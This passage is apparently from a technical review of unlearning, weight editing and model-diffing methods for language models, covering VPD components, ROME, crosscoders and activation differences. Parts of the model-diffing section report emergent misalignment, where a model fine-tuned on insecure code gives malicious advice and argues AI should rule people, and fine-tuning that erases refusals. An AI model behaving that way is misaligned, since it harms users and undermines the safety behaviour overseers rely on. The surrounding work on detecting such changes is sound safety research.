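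The researcher began with sixteen components that looked related to German. With little German training data, rescaling them worked better than a rank-1 LoRA, but LoRA overtook it as the data increased. Both usually also damaged French, Spanish and Italian. The damage was partly the researcher's mistake, because the penalty meant to protect everything except German used only English training data.

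Most of the components' labels described foreign-language text in general. Only one mentioned German alone, so the researcher dropped the other fifteen components and trained a single number. The remaining component belongs to the value matrix of the last attention layer, which helps determine what information moves between tokens. The table gives the amount of German text each method needed to reduce the model's performance on German to chance while raising the loss on English by less than 0.1 nats.

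| Edit | German tokens needed | Damage to other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of one component | About 4 | French and Spanish nearly untouched, Italian damaged |
| Rank-1 LoRA on every matrix | 32 | French, Spanish and Italian often badly damaged |
| Rank-4 LoRA on every matrix | 32 | Somewhat less than with rank 1 |
| Rank-1 LoRA on the component's matrix only | Fewer than the other LoRAs, but more than the single component | French, Spanish and Italian badly damaged |

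Reversing the component gave the best results. Training sometimes enlarged it enormously instead, which also ruined the model's German but did more harm elsewhere. After seeing the damage to Italian, the researcher rechecked the texts that activate the component and found that it was not purely German. Its label was incomplete, as was the label of the SAE latent for living rooms that missed the French phrase.

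As the researcher points out, the figure of four tokens understates the data behind the method. VPD had already trained on a lot of text, including German, and somebody had already labelled the components from examples that activate them, whereas the LoRAs were trained without either advantage. A better argument for the method is that it preserved French and Spanish even though nobody had specified that it should. LoRA might well have preserved them too if they had been added to the penalty, but people who edit a model can't list everything they want to protect. The last row of the table also shows that knowing which matrix to edit wasn't enough.

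A reader asked whether an SAE would have worked just as well, since it could also have been trained on German text and had its latents labelled. The researcher hadn't tested this and wasn't sure what the closest equivalent would be. SAE directions describe activations, so one could fix one side of a LoRA update to a latent's direction, but the other side would still have to be learned, which would require many more trained parameters. A constant steering vector against German would slightly disturb every run, including those without German.

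The researcher's answer leaves out two of the methods above. DSG acts only when the chosen latents are active on enough of the text, which avoids the problem with constant steering, and PISCES already turns SAE directions into weight edits. It would be reasonable to test either method on the same small model, though someone would first have to train an SAE for it. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that a component can be better than LoRA when German data are scarce, but not that weight components are better than dictionaries.

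The edit may also be easy to undo. It only changes the German component's multiplier, so adding $(1-s)\,u_cv_c^{\top}$ to the matrix restores the original exactly. A small LoRA could learn this rank-1 change, but the experiment didn't test relearning, so how much data that would take is unknown. No published work seems to have tested components from APD, SPD, VPD or ASPD on WMDP, TOFU or MUSE, or against relearning. Besides the German experiment, the closest result is an edit that erased a model's numpy and pandas completions. Cao and colleagues deleted components from larger models but didn't test what the models could still answer.

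*AI Engram* (2026) splits weights for unlearning in a simpler way, using labelled text for each concept. If $\Sigma_i$ is the covariance of a layer's inputs on text about concept $i$, that concept's share of the matrix is

$$W_i = W\,\Sigma_i\Big(\sum_j \Sigma_j\Big)^{\dagger}$$

where $\dagger$ denotes the pseudoinverse. Subtracting $W_i$ removes the concept, and subtracting several shares removes several at once without further training. This is exact if each concept uses its own input directions. Suppose instead that two concepts share one direction, on which the first has a variance of 3 and the second a variance of 1. The first concept's share is then three quarters of the weight in that direction, and subtracting it leaves both concepts with a quarter of their original response. Superposition makes overlaps like this likely in a real model.

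### Removing memorised text

Models also memorise passages word for word. According to Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, Llama 3.1 70B can produce nearly the whole first Harry Potter book when given its opening words. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) remove such memorisation without first identifying the memorised passages.

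The method depends on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a given direction. Suppose a direction that helps with grammar has a curvature of 1 on each of 1,000 texts, while a direction that stores one memorised passage has a curvature of 100 on that passage and 0 on the other 999 texts. The average curvature is 1 for the grammar direction and 0.1 for the memorised passage. Removing the directions with low average curvature should therefore remove recitation and keep skills that help with many texts.

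To estimate the curvature, the researchers collect the inputs to a weight matrix and the gradients at its output over about 20 million tokens. They compute the eigenvectors $v_j$ of the inputs' covariance matrix, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, and the eigenvectors $u_i$ of the gradients' covariance matrix, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The matrix then becomes

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j$$

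and each rank-1 piece has an estimated curvature of $\lambda_i\mu_j$. In OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, they kept the pieces with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest from two MLP matrices in each of three late layers. These pieces add up to $W$, as VPD's components do together with the residual, but nobody trained them to be sparse or readable.

The table gives the share of memorised passages that the edited model still reproduced exactly. BalancedSubnet, the main baseline, uses examples of memorised text to learn which individual weights to switch off. The simpler SVD method drops the components of a matrix with the smallest singular values. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

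| Method | Passages from training data | Historical quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

BalancedSubnet did well on the kind of text it had trained on but left most of the quotations intact. The curvature method did much better on the quotations, but SVD nearly matched it without needing activations or gradients. On the smaller OLMo-2 1B, the curvature method had a clearer lead, with 28% of the quotations still recited, compared with 40% for SVD. Neither method is entirely free of labels, because choosing which layers to edit relied on memorised passages.

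The edit also weakened abilities other than reciting memorised text. The model kept 95–106% of its original scores on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions that came with a source to read from, but only 74–86% on questions it had to answer from memory and 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem, it wrote out the same reasoning as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall fell most for rare facts. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%, while accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, barely changed.

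Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and the recall of rare facts, like recitation, rely on narrow, specialised directions in the weights. The method may suit a company that worries about copyright and can accept some loss of arithmetic ability. It is less suitable for dangerous knowledge, because it can't target a single subject and would remove many harmless facts along with the harmful ones.

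### Whether it helps to know where knowledge is stored

All these weight edits assume that changing the right part of a model works better than changing some other part. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, using the invented authors in TOFU. Three published methods for locating knowledge each selected 10% of the MLP neurons, and training could change only the write directions of those neurons. Selecting the neurons at random gave a better overall trade-off between forgetting and retention than any of the three methods, on both models.

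The published methods might have picked the wrong neurons, so Lee and colleagues set up a test in which they knew where the knowledge was stored. They first trained a model on the authors it should keep, then taught it the authors it should forget while updating only a random 10% of the neurons' write directions. Those write directions therefore had to hold all the new knowledge. The researchers then ran unlearning twice, once on those neurons and once on a different random 10%.

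With four unlearning methods, including RMU, changing the right neurons gave no significant advantage over changing the wrong ones on either model, and sometimes the wrong ones did slightly better. Training on the wrong signal doesn't fully explain this, because the wrong neurons also did about as well as the right ones when the researchers trained each layer to imitate the model that had never seen the forgotten authors.

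This is strong evidence against assuming that better localisation leads to better unlearning, but it doesn't rule out an advantage for weight components. Lee and colleagues restricted training to chosen parts of the model but allowed any change there. The German edit also fixed the direction of the change, and it did much better than a LoRA confined to the same matrix. Lee and colleagues' artificial set-up may also differ from ordinary pretraining, which can spread a fact across the whole network, including attention.

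The experiment also measured forgetting without trying to relearn the facts. The runs that changed the wrong neurons left the write directions that had stored the forgotten authors unchanged. The model did just as well on the tests of forgetting, but the facts may have been easier to relearn.

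## Making a precise edit to the weights

Some edits replace a behaviour rather than remove it, for instance by correcting an outdated fact or changing how a model completes a certain phrase. Researchers have used weight components to make such edits by hand in small models, with few side effects. However, older methods rewrite facts reliably without any decomposition, and experiments with those methods suggest that one may not need to find where a model stores something to change it.

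### From a component to an edit

An editor starts by looking for a component that responds to the right inputs. Automatic descriptions narrow the search, and the texts on which a component has high causal importance show whether its description is accurate. The editor then gives the component a new write direction $u'$:

$$W' = W + (u' - u_c)\,v_c^{\top}$$

The read direction stays the same, so the component acts on the same inputs but writes a different output. Setting $u' = 0$ deletes the component. The last step is to measure the intended and off-target effects separately, because a stronger edit usually increases both.

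Deleting a component can remove only part of a behaviour. On the prompt "< u , v", VPD's small model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues found two components in different layers that contribute strongly to this prediction. Deleting one lowered the probability to 0.158, deleting the other lowered it to 0.243, and deleting both lowered it to 0.046. The model then favoured other closing marks such as ")", so it still predicted a closing mark but no longer the right type. A set of 14 components was enough to predict ">", but the search kept 158 when the prediction also had to withstand adversarial masks. An editor who considers only the smallest set that produces a behaviour may therefore miss most of the components that support it.

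### The emoticon edit

Bushnaq and colleagues also rewrote a component to make the same model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". The edit had to target emoticons specifically, because colons, semicolons and equals signs have many other uses. Six components in the third layer's MLP output matrix are active on the first character of an emoticon and have little or no activity on the same character elsewhere. The researchers chose one described as "punctuation marks starting an emoticon".

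Every token has an unembedding direction, and the further the final activation points along it, the more likely the model is to predict that token. If $e_o$ is the unembedding direction for "o", the edited matrix is

$$W' = W - \left(u_c + \alpha\,\frac{e_o}{\|e_o\|}\right)v_c^{\top}$$

This replaces what the component used to write with $-\alpha\,e_o/\|e_o\|$. The minus sign is needed because $v_c \cdot x$ is negative where this component is active. If $v_c \cdot x = -2$ at the start of an emoticon and $\alpha = 3$, the component now adds 6 units of the "o" direction. It adds nothing where $v_c \cdot x = 0$.

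For comparison, the researchers trained LoRAs on the same matrix, using either 10 or 947 passages. Each passage contained the start of an emoticon and the 20 tokens on either side. The training rewarded "o" as the next token and penalised changes to the predictions on the rest of the passage. The researchers then measured how much each edit changed the model's predictions on the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon's start, and on general text.

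The LoRA trained on 10 passages had a better trade-off than the manual edit on text near emoticons, but not on general text. This makes sense because ten passages about emoticons contain little information about what to preserve elsewhere, while the component's read direction already limits where the manual edit acts. In the German experiment, the manual edit had a similar advantage on languages that nobody had thought to protect. The LoRA trained on 947 passages had a better trade-off than the manual edit both near emoticons and on general text.

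The researchers used the VPD component itself to find emoticons, both for training the LoRAs and for scoring the edits. This helped the LoRAs, but it also means that the scores exclude any emoticon the component misses. A list of emoticons from another source would give a fairer test. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated components. Goodfire describes the edit's off-target effects as about as low as those of fine-tuning, but concedes that a performance gap remains.

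A better edit may well be possible, since this was the first technique tried. The one layer after the edited layer also reads the "o" direction, which may cause some of the side effects. The editor could look for a direction that promotes "o" without disturbing that layer. The editor could also fix a LoRA's read direction to the component's and train only its write direction, so that VPD determines when the edit acts and the training data determine what it does.

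### Decomposing only what the edit needs

A full VPD decomposition is a lot of work for one edit. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Antoine Vigouroux and Lee Sharkey, July 2026) proposes a method that takes less work, called targeted parameter decomposition. It decomposes only the parts of a model that process chosen target data, which can be as little as one prompt.

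Running VPD on the target data alone would reproduce the model's outputs on that data but leave the components partly arbitrary. For example, the earlier matrix sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,2)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(3,0)$. If the target data contain only $(1,0)$, a component with $u = (0,2)$ gives the right output whether $v$ is $(1,0)$ or $(1,5)$. But deleting the component with $v = (1,5)$ changes the output for $(0,1)$ from $(3,0)$ to $(3,-10)$.

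Targeted decomposition avoids this by training on a second stream of ordinary text alongside the target data. During training, each matrix becomes

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,u_cv_c^{\top} + m_\Delta\Big(W - \sum_c u_cv_c^{\top}\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is the residual component $\Delta$. In VPD it should be small, but here it holds everything the method doesn't need to explain. On target data, an adversary can set $m_\Delta$ anywhere between 0 and 1, so the learned components have to reproduce the output without relying on $\Delta$. On ordinary text, $m_\Delta$ is always 1, and training randomly weakens components with low importance. The penalty on causal importance applies to both data streams but never to $\Delta$.

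Suppose the ordinary text includes the input $(0,1)$. If the component with $v = (1,5)$ counts as unimportant there, switching it off produces $(3,-10)$ and a large error. If it counts as important, the penalty rises. The version with $v = (1,0)$ avoids both the error and the higher penalty, so training favours it. Operations that matter only on ordinary text end up in $\Delta$, where they add nothing to the penalty.

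Targeting specific inputs makes the problem much smaller. In a toy network with 100 known mechanisms, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three inputs and recovered exactly the three mechanisms that process them. Training took about 500 steps instead of 2,500.

They then tried the method on VPD's four-layer language model with two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". These lines load two popular Python libraries, and programmers nearly always continue them with "np" and "pd". Two runs with different random seeds agreed well, especially on read directions. Decomposing both prompts together gave 77 components, 69 of which closely matched components found by decomposing each prompt separately.

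However, the same two prompts activate 1,708 components in the full decomposition. The targeted method can merge components that are always active together in fixed proportions on the target data, even if they do different things elsewhere. Anyone who wants to edit two behaviours separately should therefore include examples in the target data that contain one without the other.

### A submodel for CSS

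Vigouroux and Sharkey also applied the method to a broader target, all the CSS (the language that sets the appearance of web pages) in the model's training data. This used about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 components, compared with the full decomposition's 9,972. When they ran the model with only those components, its divergence from the original model was about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried. The submodel tended to output "the" when given English text and "count" when given Python code.

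Isolating an ability is easier than removing it. Deleting all 1,638 components would make the model worse at other text, because many of them are also active there. The researchers looked instead for components that are often active on CSS and rarely on anything else. One of these responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python, and another helps predict units such as "px" after a number. In three examples, deleting a single component made the model worse at CSS without affecting its performance on other languages, but this fell well short of removing its ability to write CSS.

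### Erasing two completions, then swapping them

The most convincing edits are in a 12-layer model with 85 million non-embedding parameters. The method found 248 components for the numpy and pandas prompts. The researchers deleted each one separately and measured how much this hurt the model's performance on both prompts and on more than 100,000 tokens of general text. Some components mattered only for numpy, some only for pandas, and some for both. The last group included components with general uses, such as one active at the start of every line.

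Deleting the components specific to one prompt erased its completion, while the divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. In a repeat of the experiment with a decomposition trained only on the two prompts, every component had heavy side effects, which is consistent with the two-dimensional example.

A successful deletion is limited evidence about what a component does. Deleting either a component that carries the answer "np" or one that only signals that an abbreviation comes next could prevent the completion. Training also rewards components that can be switched off harmlessly on unrelated text, so small side effects are partly a result of the training objective.

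Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore tried a stricter test. They swapped the write directions of a numpy component and a pandas component but kept the read directions. This should make the model complete "import numpy as" with "pd", but only if the read direction responds to the right prompt and the write direction produces the right answer. Training never optimises for such a swap. They also had to rescale the directions. Suppose $v \cdot x$ is 4 for the numpy component on its prompt and 2 for the pandas component on its own. After the swap, the numpy component would write the pandas direction twice as strongly as the original model did, so that direction has to be halved.

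The researchers chose two pairs of components in the same layer. One pair, in attention, copies information from the library's name to the word "as", and the other is in the MLP's output matrix. The edited models swapped the completions "np" and "pd", including in ordinary code. On most general text, their divergence from the original model stayed below 0.1, even where the original predicts "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons. This bound is looser than the one for deletion, but the researchers picked the pairs in advance and tried no others, so they did not select the result from many attempts.

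The researchers warn that short memorised phrases tied to particular tokens are easy targets. A fact about the world can be worded in many ways, and editing one would probably take more work on both the target data and the edit. Their largest model is also only about the size of GPT-2 small.

Another concern is that the decomposition can miss redundant components. In a toy model trained to perform the same copying task in both of its attention layers, it missed many of the duplicates. A check for hidden duplicates found no sign of a problem with numpy and pandas, but some evidence that the CSS decomposition was incomplete. The check works for only a small fraction of components, so a clean result is only mildly reassuring. The edits also weren't compared with a LoRA or with any fact-editing method.

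### Editing facts without a decomposition

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known fact-editing method, ROME, in 2022. It treats an MLP's output matrix as a lookup table that receives a pattern for a subject, such as the Space Needle, and returns facts about it. To move the Space Needle from Seattle to another city, the editor records the input $k$ that the matrix receives at the last token of the subject's name. The editor then finds an output $y^*$ that would make the model name the new city, and changes the matrix to

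$$W' = W + \frac{(y^* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

where $C$ is the average of $xx^{\top}$ over the matrix's inputs $x$ on ordinary text. Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $y^*$. The factor $C^{-1}$ steers the edit away from directions that are common in other text, which limits the side effects.

Like an edit to a weight component, ROME adds a rank-1 matrix that reads one direction and writes another. But it computes both directions from a single fact, so it needs no decomposition. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can edit many facts at once. Researchers are still improving these methods, and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) covers the optimality and stability of making many edits one after another.

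Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, score such edits in a way that would also suit weight components. If an edit raises the probability of the new answer from $p$ to $p'$, its rewrite score is

$$\frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

which is 1 for a complete success. They compute the same score on paraphrases of the prompt, because an edit that works for only one wording hasn't changed the fact. A third score checks similar subjects. An edit that moves Paris to another country, for example, should leave Marseille in France.

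Language models can now write weight edits. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports results on six simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or adding seven to a number. The unedited model scored almost zero without examples in the prompt and averaged 89% with sixteen. After edits by models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, it averaged between 88% and 93%. After scripted edits, it averaged less than 60% and failed almost completely at arithmetic. Anyone who proposes editing with weight components should therefore compare their edits with those of a capable language model.

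### Finding a fact and changing it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a method for finding where a model carries a fact, to choose which layers to edit. They add noise to the subject's name until the model no longer gives the right answer. For the Space Needle, the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers. If this brings back most of the answer's probability, those layers carry the fact.

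Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing a fact to a layer predicts where an edit will work. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each fact at several layers. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, yet edits to those usual layers still worked. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

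ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little when Hase and colleagues tested fine-tuning methods, whose success varied more, and several other editing goals. One goal was to erase a fact instead of replacing it, the case where one would most expect location to matter. Across all these tests, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit in one layer can override another's contribution. Their experiments cover only short factual prompts and whole layers.

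A successful edit also doesn't show that the editor found the right place. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to pick the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, that best separated true from false answers. Applying simple steering vectors at these heads made the model more truthful, while applying them at random heads mostly did nothing. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random heads often did just as well. Of 24 heads chosen at random and edited one at a time, five were each enough to match fine-tuning across the whole model.

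The location of an edit may matter more for how long it lasts and what else it damages. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) confined training to the components that look up facts. Their edits held up better across question formats, were harder to undo by retraining and had fewer side effects than the baselines.

Weight components avoid part of the problem when the edit is a deletion. Causal tracing shows which activations carry a fact, whereas causal importance predicts the effect of removing a piece of the weights, which is the edit itself. If the prediction is right and the model has no backup mechanism, the deletion will work. The components may not be good enough for this in larger models, since Cao and colleagues found that deleting VPD components was no more precise than deleting random ones.

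A component that the model needs for the old answer isn't necessarily the best one to rewrite to produce a new answer. The swap shows that it can be a good place for the edit, but Vigouroux and Sharkey didn't try the same change elsewhere. The emoticon comparison doesn't show whether another place would work better either, because the LoRAs changed the same matrix as the manual edit.

The component edit still needs to be compared with an equally careful edit made elsewhere in the model. For the numpy and pandas prompts, one could train a rank-1 change in a randomly chosen layer until it swaps the completions as reliably as the component edit does. If that change has no worse side effects on general text and lasts as well under further training, finding the components didn't help with the edit. Because a new fact can be written into many different layers, components are more likely to have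 an advantage in side effects and durability than in whether the edit works at all.

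## Finding what fine-tuning changed

Model diffing tries to find out what a fine-tuned model does differently by comparing it with the model it started from. Fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than pretraining, so the difference between the two models should be easier to understand than either model as a whole.

Reading the training data helps but may not be enough. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that ten training examples, none explicitly toxic, could make Llama 2 7B Chat highly compliant with harmful instructions. People who download an open model often don't have its training data. Most diffing methods therefore run the original and fine-tuned models on general text and compare their activations. Others start from the difference between their weights.

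### How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder for two models gives each latent one strength per token and two decoder directions, one for each model. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who introduced crosscoders in 2024, judged whether a latent belongs to one model by comparing the lengths of its two directions. For latent $j$, with directions $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$, the measure is

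$$r_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

The value of $r_j$ is 1 if the base model's direction has zero length, 0.5 if the two directions are equally long, and 0 if the chat model's direction has zero length. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent "chat-only" if $r_j$ is at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

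They trained a standard crosscoder on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and 3,176 latents met this criterion. Relatively few of these latents were interpretable, so they can't simply be read as a list of concepts that chat training added. The researchers traced the problem to the penalty in the crosscoder's loss.

### Shared concepts that look new

Minder and colleagues call one of the two faults complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model. If the crosscoder reconstructs these as $c$ and $b$, its loss for the concept is

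$$(1-c)^2 + (0.2-b)^2 + \lambda(c+b)$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, the minimum is at $c = 0.8$ and $b = 0$. The penalty sets the base model's direction to zero, so $r_j = 1$ even though the base model also has the concept.

The other fault, latent decoupling, can occur when a concept is equally strong in both models. The crosscoder can represent the concept with one shared latent, or with a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are active on the same tokens. If each direction contributes 3 to the penalty, the total is 6 either way, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents that pointed in exactly the same direction.

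To detect both faults, they developed Latent Scaling, which measures how much of a latent each model's activations contain. For model $m$, with activation $h^m(x_i)$ on input $x_i$ and latent strength $f_j(x_i)$, they compute

$$\beta_j^m = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^m(x_i)\big\|^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio $\nu_j$ near 0 means that the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it about equally. In the shrinkage example the ratio is 0.2, which is the concept's true relative strength. To tell the faults apart, the researchers repeat the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations and on the error it leaves. If the missing concept is in the error, the cause is shrinkage. If it is in the reconstruction, other latents already represent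 it, and the cause is decoupling.

Most of the 3,176 latents failed this test. Minder and colleagues then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which limits the number of active latents instead of penalising their size. This removes the pressure to shrink a weak direction to zero, and it means a second latent for the same concept takes an active slot that another concept could use. The new crosscoder had fewer chat-only latents, but most of them were genuine. More of its 3,176 latents with the highest $r_j$ passed the test than in the standard crosscoder, at every threshold.

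Many of the genuine ones are also easy to interpret. One is active when a user states something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Another responds much more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?" Several respond to different reasons for refusing a request.

### Whether the latents explain the change in behaviour

A latent may be easy to interpret yet have little effect on the chat model's behavior. Minder and colleagues tested this by taking the base model's activation, adding the chat directions of chosen latents, and feeding the result into the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how far the predictions diverged from the chat model's normal ones. If the latents capture what fine-tuning changed, the predictions should diverge much less than they do with the base activation alone.

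When the BatchTopK crosscoder's 3,176 most chat-specific latents were split in half by $r_j$, the half with higher values closed 50% of the gap near the start of an answer, and the other half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, a high $r_j$ didn't predict a larger effect, but Latent Scaling still identified the latents that mattered.

All the latents together closed 78% of the gap near the start of an answer but only 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction did. About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at those tokens alone, without a dictionary, worked as well as or slightly better than adding the better half of the latents.

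The crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that now responds to different inputs. This matters when checking whether fine-tuning gave a model a dangerous capability or only made it more likely to use one it already had.

### Dictionaries trained on the difference

Three members of the same team, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), soon questioned whether crosscoders were the right tool. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, they trained an ordinary SAE on the chat model's activation minus the base model's. They point out that a crosscoder is biased toward learning shared latents, because a shared latent helps reconstruct both models' activations but takes up only one place in the dictionary.

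Small errors also do more harm in a crosscoder than in a difference SAE. Suppose an activation is 100 in the base model and 101 in the chat model. A crosscoder that is 1% off on one of them has an error as large as the whole difference, yet its reconstruction looks excellent. A difference SAE is trained only on the difference of 1, so it has to use all its latents to represent what changed.

Dumas and colleagues repeated the behavioural test on the same pair of Gemma models, with these results:

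| Dictionary | Gap closed by its reconstruction | Gap closed by what it failed to reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Difference SAE | 88% | 30% |

The two percentages in each row needn't add up to 100, because the divergence between predictions isn't a sum of separate contributions. A difference SAE with only 2,304 latents still closed 82% of the gap, so the method's advantage didn't come from dictionary size. When the researchers used Latent Scaling to select only latents specific to the chat model, the difference SAE closed roughly 40–60% of the gap, compared with 10–20% for the crosscoder and for an SAE trained on the chat model alone.

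This is good evidence for difference SAEs, but it comes from one layer of one pair of small models. Nobody has a complete list of what chat training changed in Gemma, so the test can show that a dictionary captures the change, but not that its descriptions are right. Dumas and colleagues make this point too, and propose testing diffing methods on models with known modifications.

Activation differences may also contain structure that existing dictionaries miss. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B with LoRA and passed the activation differences through Google DeepMind's published SAEs for the base model. The reconstruction error was larger than the signal at every layer tested, so predicting zero would have given a smaller error. SAEs trained on the differences had errors of 34–65% of the signal.

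Some of that gap is expected, because the published SAEs were trained to reconstruct whole activations, not differences alone. Prasanth K also reports that the new latents pointed in directions unlike any in the published dictionaries, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.071. But a random direction's best match among 16,384 others in 3,584 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.066. The new latents may represent something new, or many may have barely moved from their random starting points. The experiment didn't test whether they affect the model's behaviour.

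### Persona latents and unexpected side effects

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained to write insecure code also starts to give malicious advice or argue that AI should rule over people. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that latents for personas (kinds of character a model can play) control this effect.

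OpenAI's method doesn't need a new dictionary for the fine-tuned model. As Dumas and colleagues describe it, OpenAI took an SAE trained on the base model, looked for latents that were more active in the fine-tuned model, and kept those with a strong causal effect on the behaviour. The persona directions exist in both models, and fine-tuning makes them reliably active, so a search for latents that exist only in the fine-tuned model could miss them.

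Dumas and colleagues tried a version of this on Gemma's chat training and couldn't interpret the latents they found. They had left out the causal filter, and suggest that chat training may also change too much for the method to work. The filter requires someone to know which behaviour they are investigating, so the method can explain a misaligned persona that testers have noticed but may be less useful for finding a problem nobody suspects.

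*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents MNEME, a system for predicting side effects without such a hint. It trains a BatchTopK crosscoder on about 200 million tokens of general text and uses Latent Scaling to find latents that fine-tuning strengthened or weakened. A language model then describes these latents and sorts the descriptions into categories. For example, if chemistry latents weaken after a model unlearns hazardous biology, MNEME predicts that the model has become worse at chemistry.

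The researchers compared these predictions with the subjects on which the models' exam scores had dropped. MNEME's accuracy was 96% and 92% on two Llama models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. Its accuracy on a third model, Zephyr-7B, is given as 98% in the text and 88% in the chart. Random choices scored 47%, and GPT-4o's predictions based only on the subject of the fine-tuning scored 41–47%.

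These figures are less impressive than they look because "accuracy" here means the share of damaged subjects that MNEME named, so a system that predicted damage to every subject would score 100%. In the test on emergent misalignment, MNEME found 68% of the known harmful behaviours with no false alarms, although the paper's introduction gives 50%. On a related exam benchmark, the reported accuracy is 92% and the recall is 63%, even though the stated definition makes them the same quantity.

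GPT-4o's guesses also beat MNEME in one setting, scoring 94.1% to MNEME's 92.9% after harmless fine-tuning on general instructions, which can weaken a model's refusals. The researchers think GPT-4o did well because of prior knowledge that such training can erase safety behaviour. After fine-tuning on the ten examples that make a model obedient, MNEME scored 82% and GPT-4o 37%. Surprising side effects are the most important to detect, and a crosscoder seems to be worth the effort for them.

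### Raw activation differences after narrow fine-tuning

Averaging may be enough to find a narrow change. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on 10,000 random web texts and subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens. They average the differences separately for each position. If $h_j$ is the activation at position $j$, the result is

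$$\bar\delta_j = \text{mean over texts of }\big(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{base}}\big)$$

The average can reveal what the fine-tuning was about, even though the web texts have nothing to do with it. The researchers insert the average into a prompt that makes the model repeat words, and they record which words come out. They also add it to the model's activations as a steering vector. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", and the steered model answered unrelated questions with recipes.

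They tried this on 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unusual behaviour. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and 20 of them had learned false facts. AI agents based on GPT-5 then had to work out what each model had been trained to do. Some agents received the words and steered answers, while others could only question the two models.

| What the agent received | Questions it could ask | Identified the broad training goal | Identified most details |
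|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The traces seem to come from overfitting. When every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by making text about cakes more likely in every context. Resetting the fine-tuned model's activations to the base model's along this direction made three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and two of those three better at predicting ordinary text.

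This makes narrow fine-tuning an unrealistically easy test. When the researchers mixed in as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad goal. Adding a tenth as much unrelated text weakened the traces considerably, although one model also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. A method that succeeds on narrow model organisms may therefore fail on a commercial model trained on a broad mixture of data.

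### Dictionaries against the simple baseline

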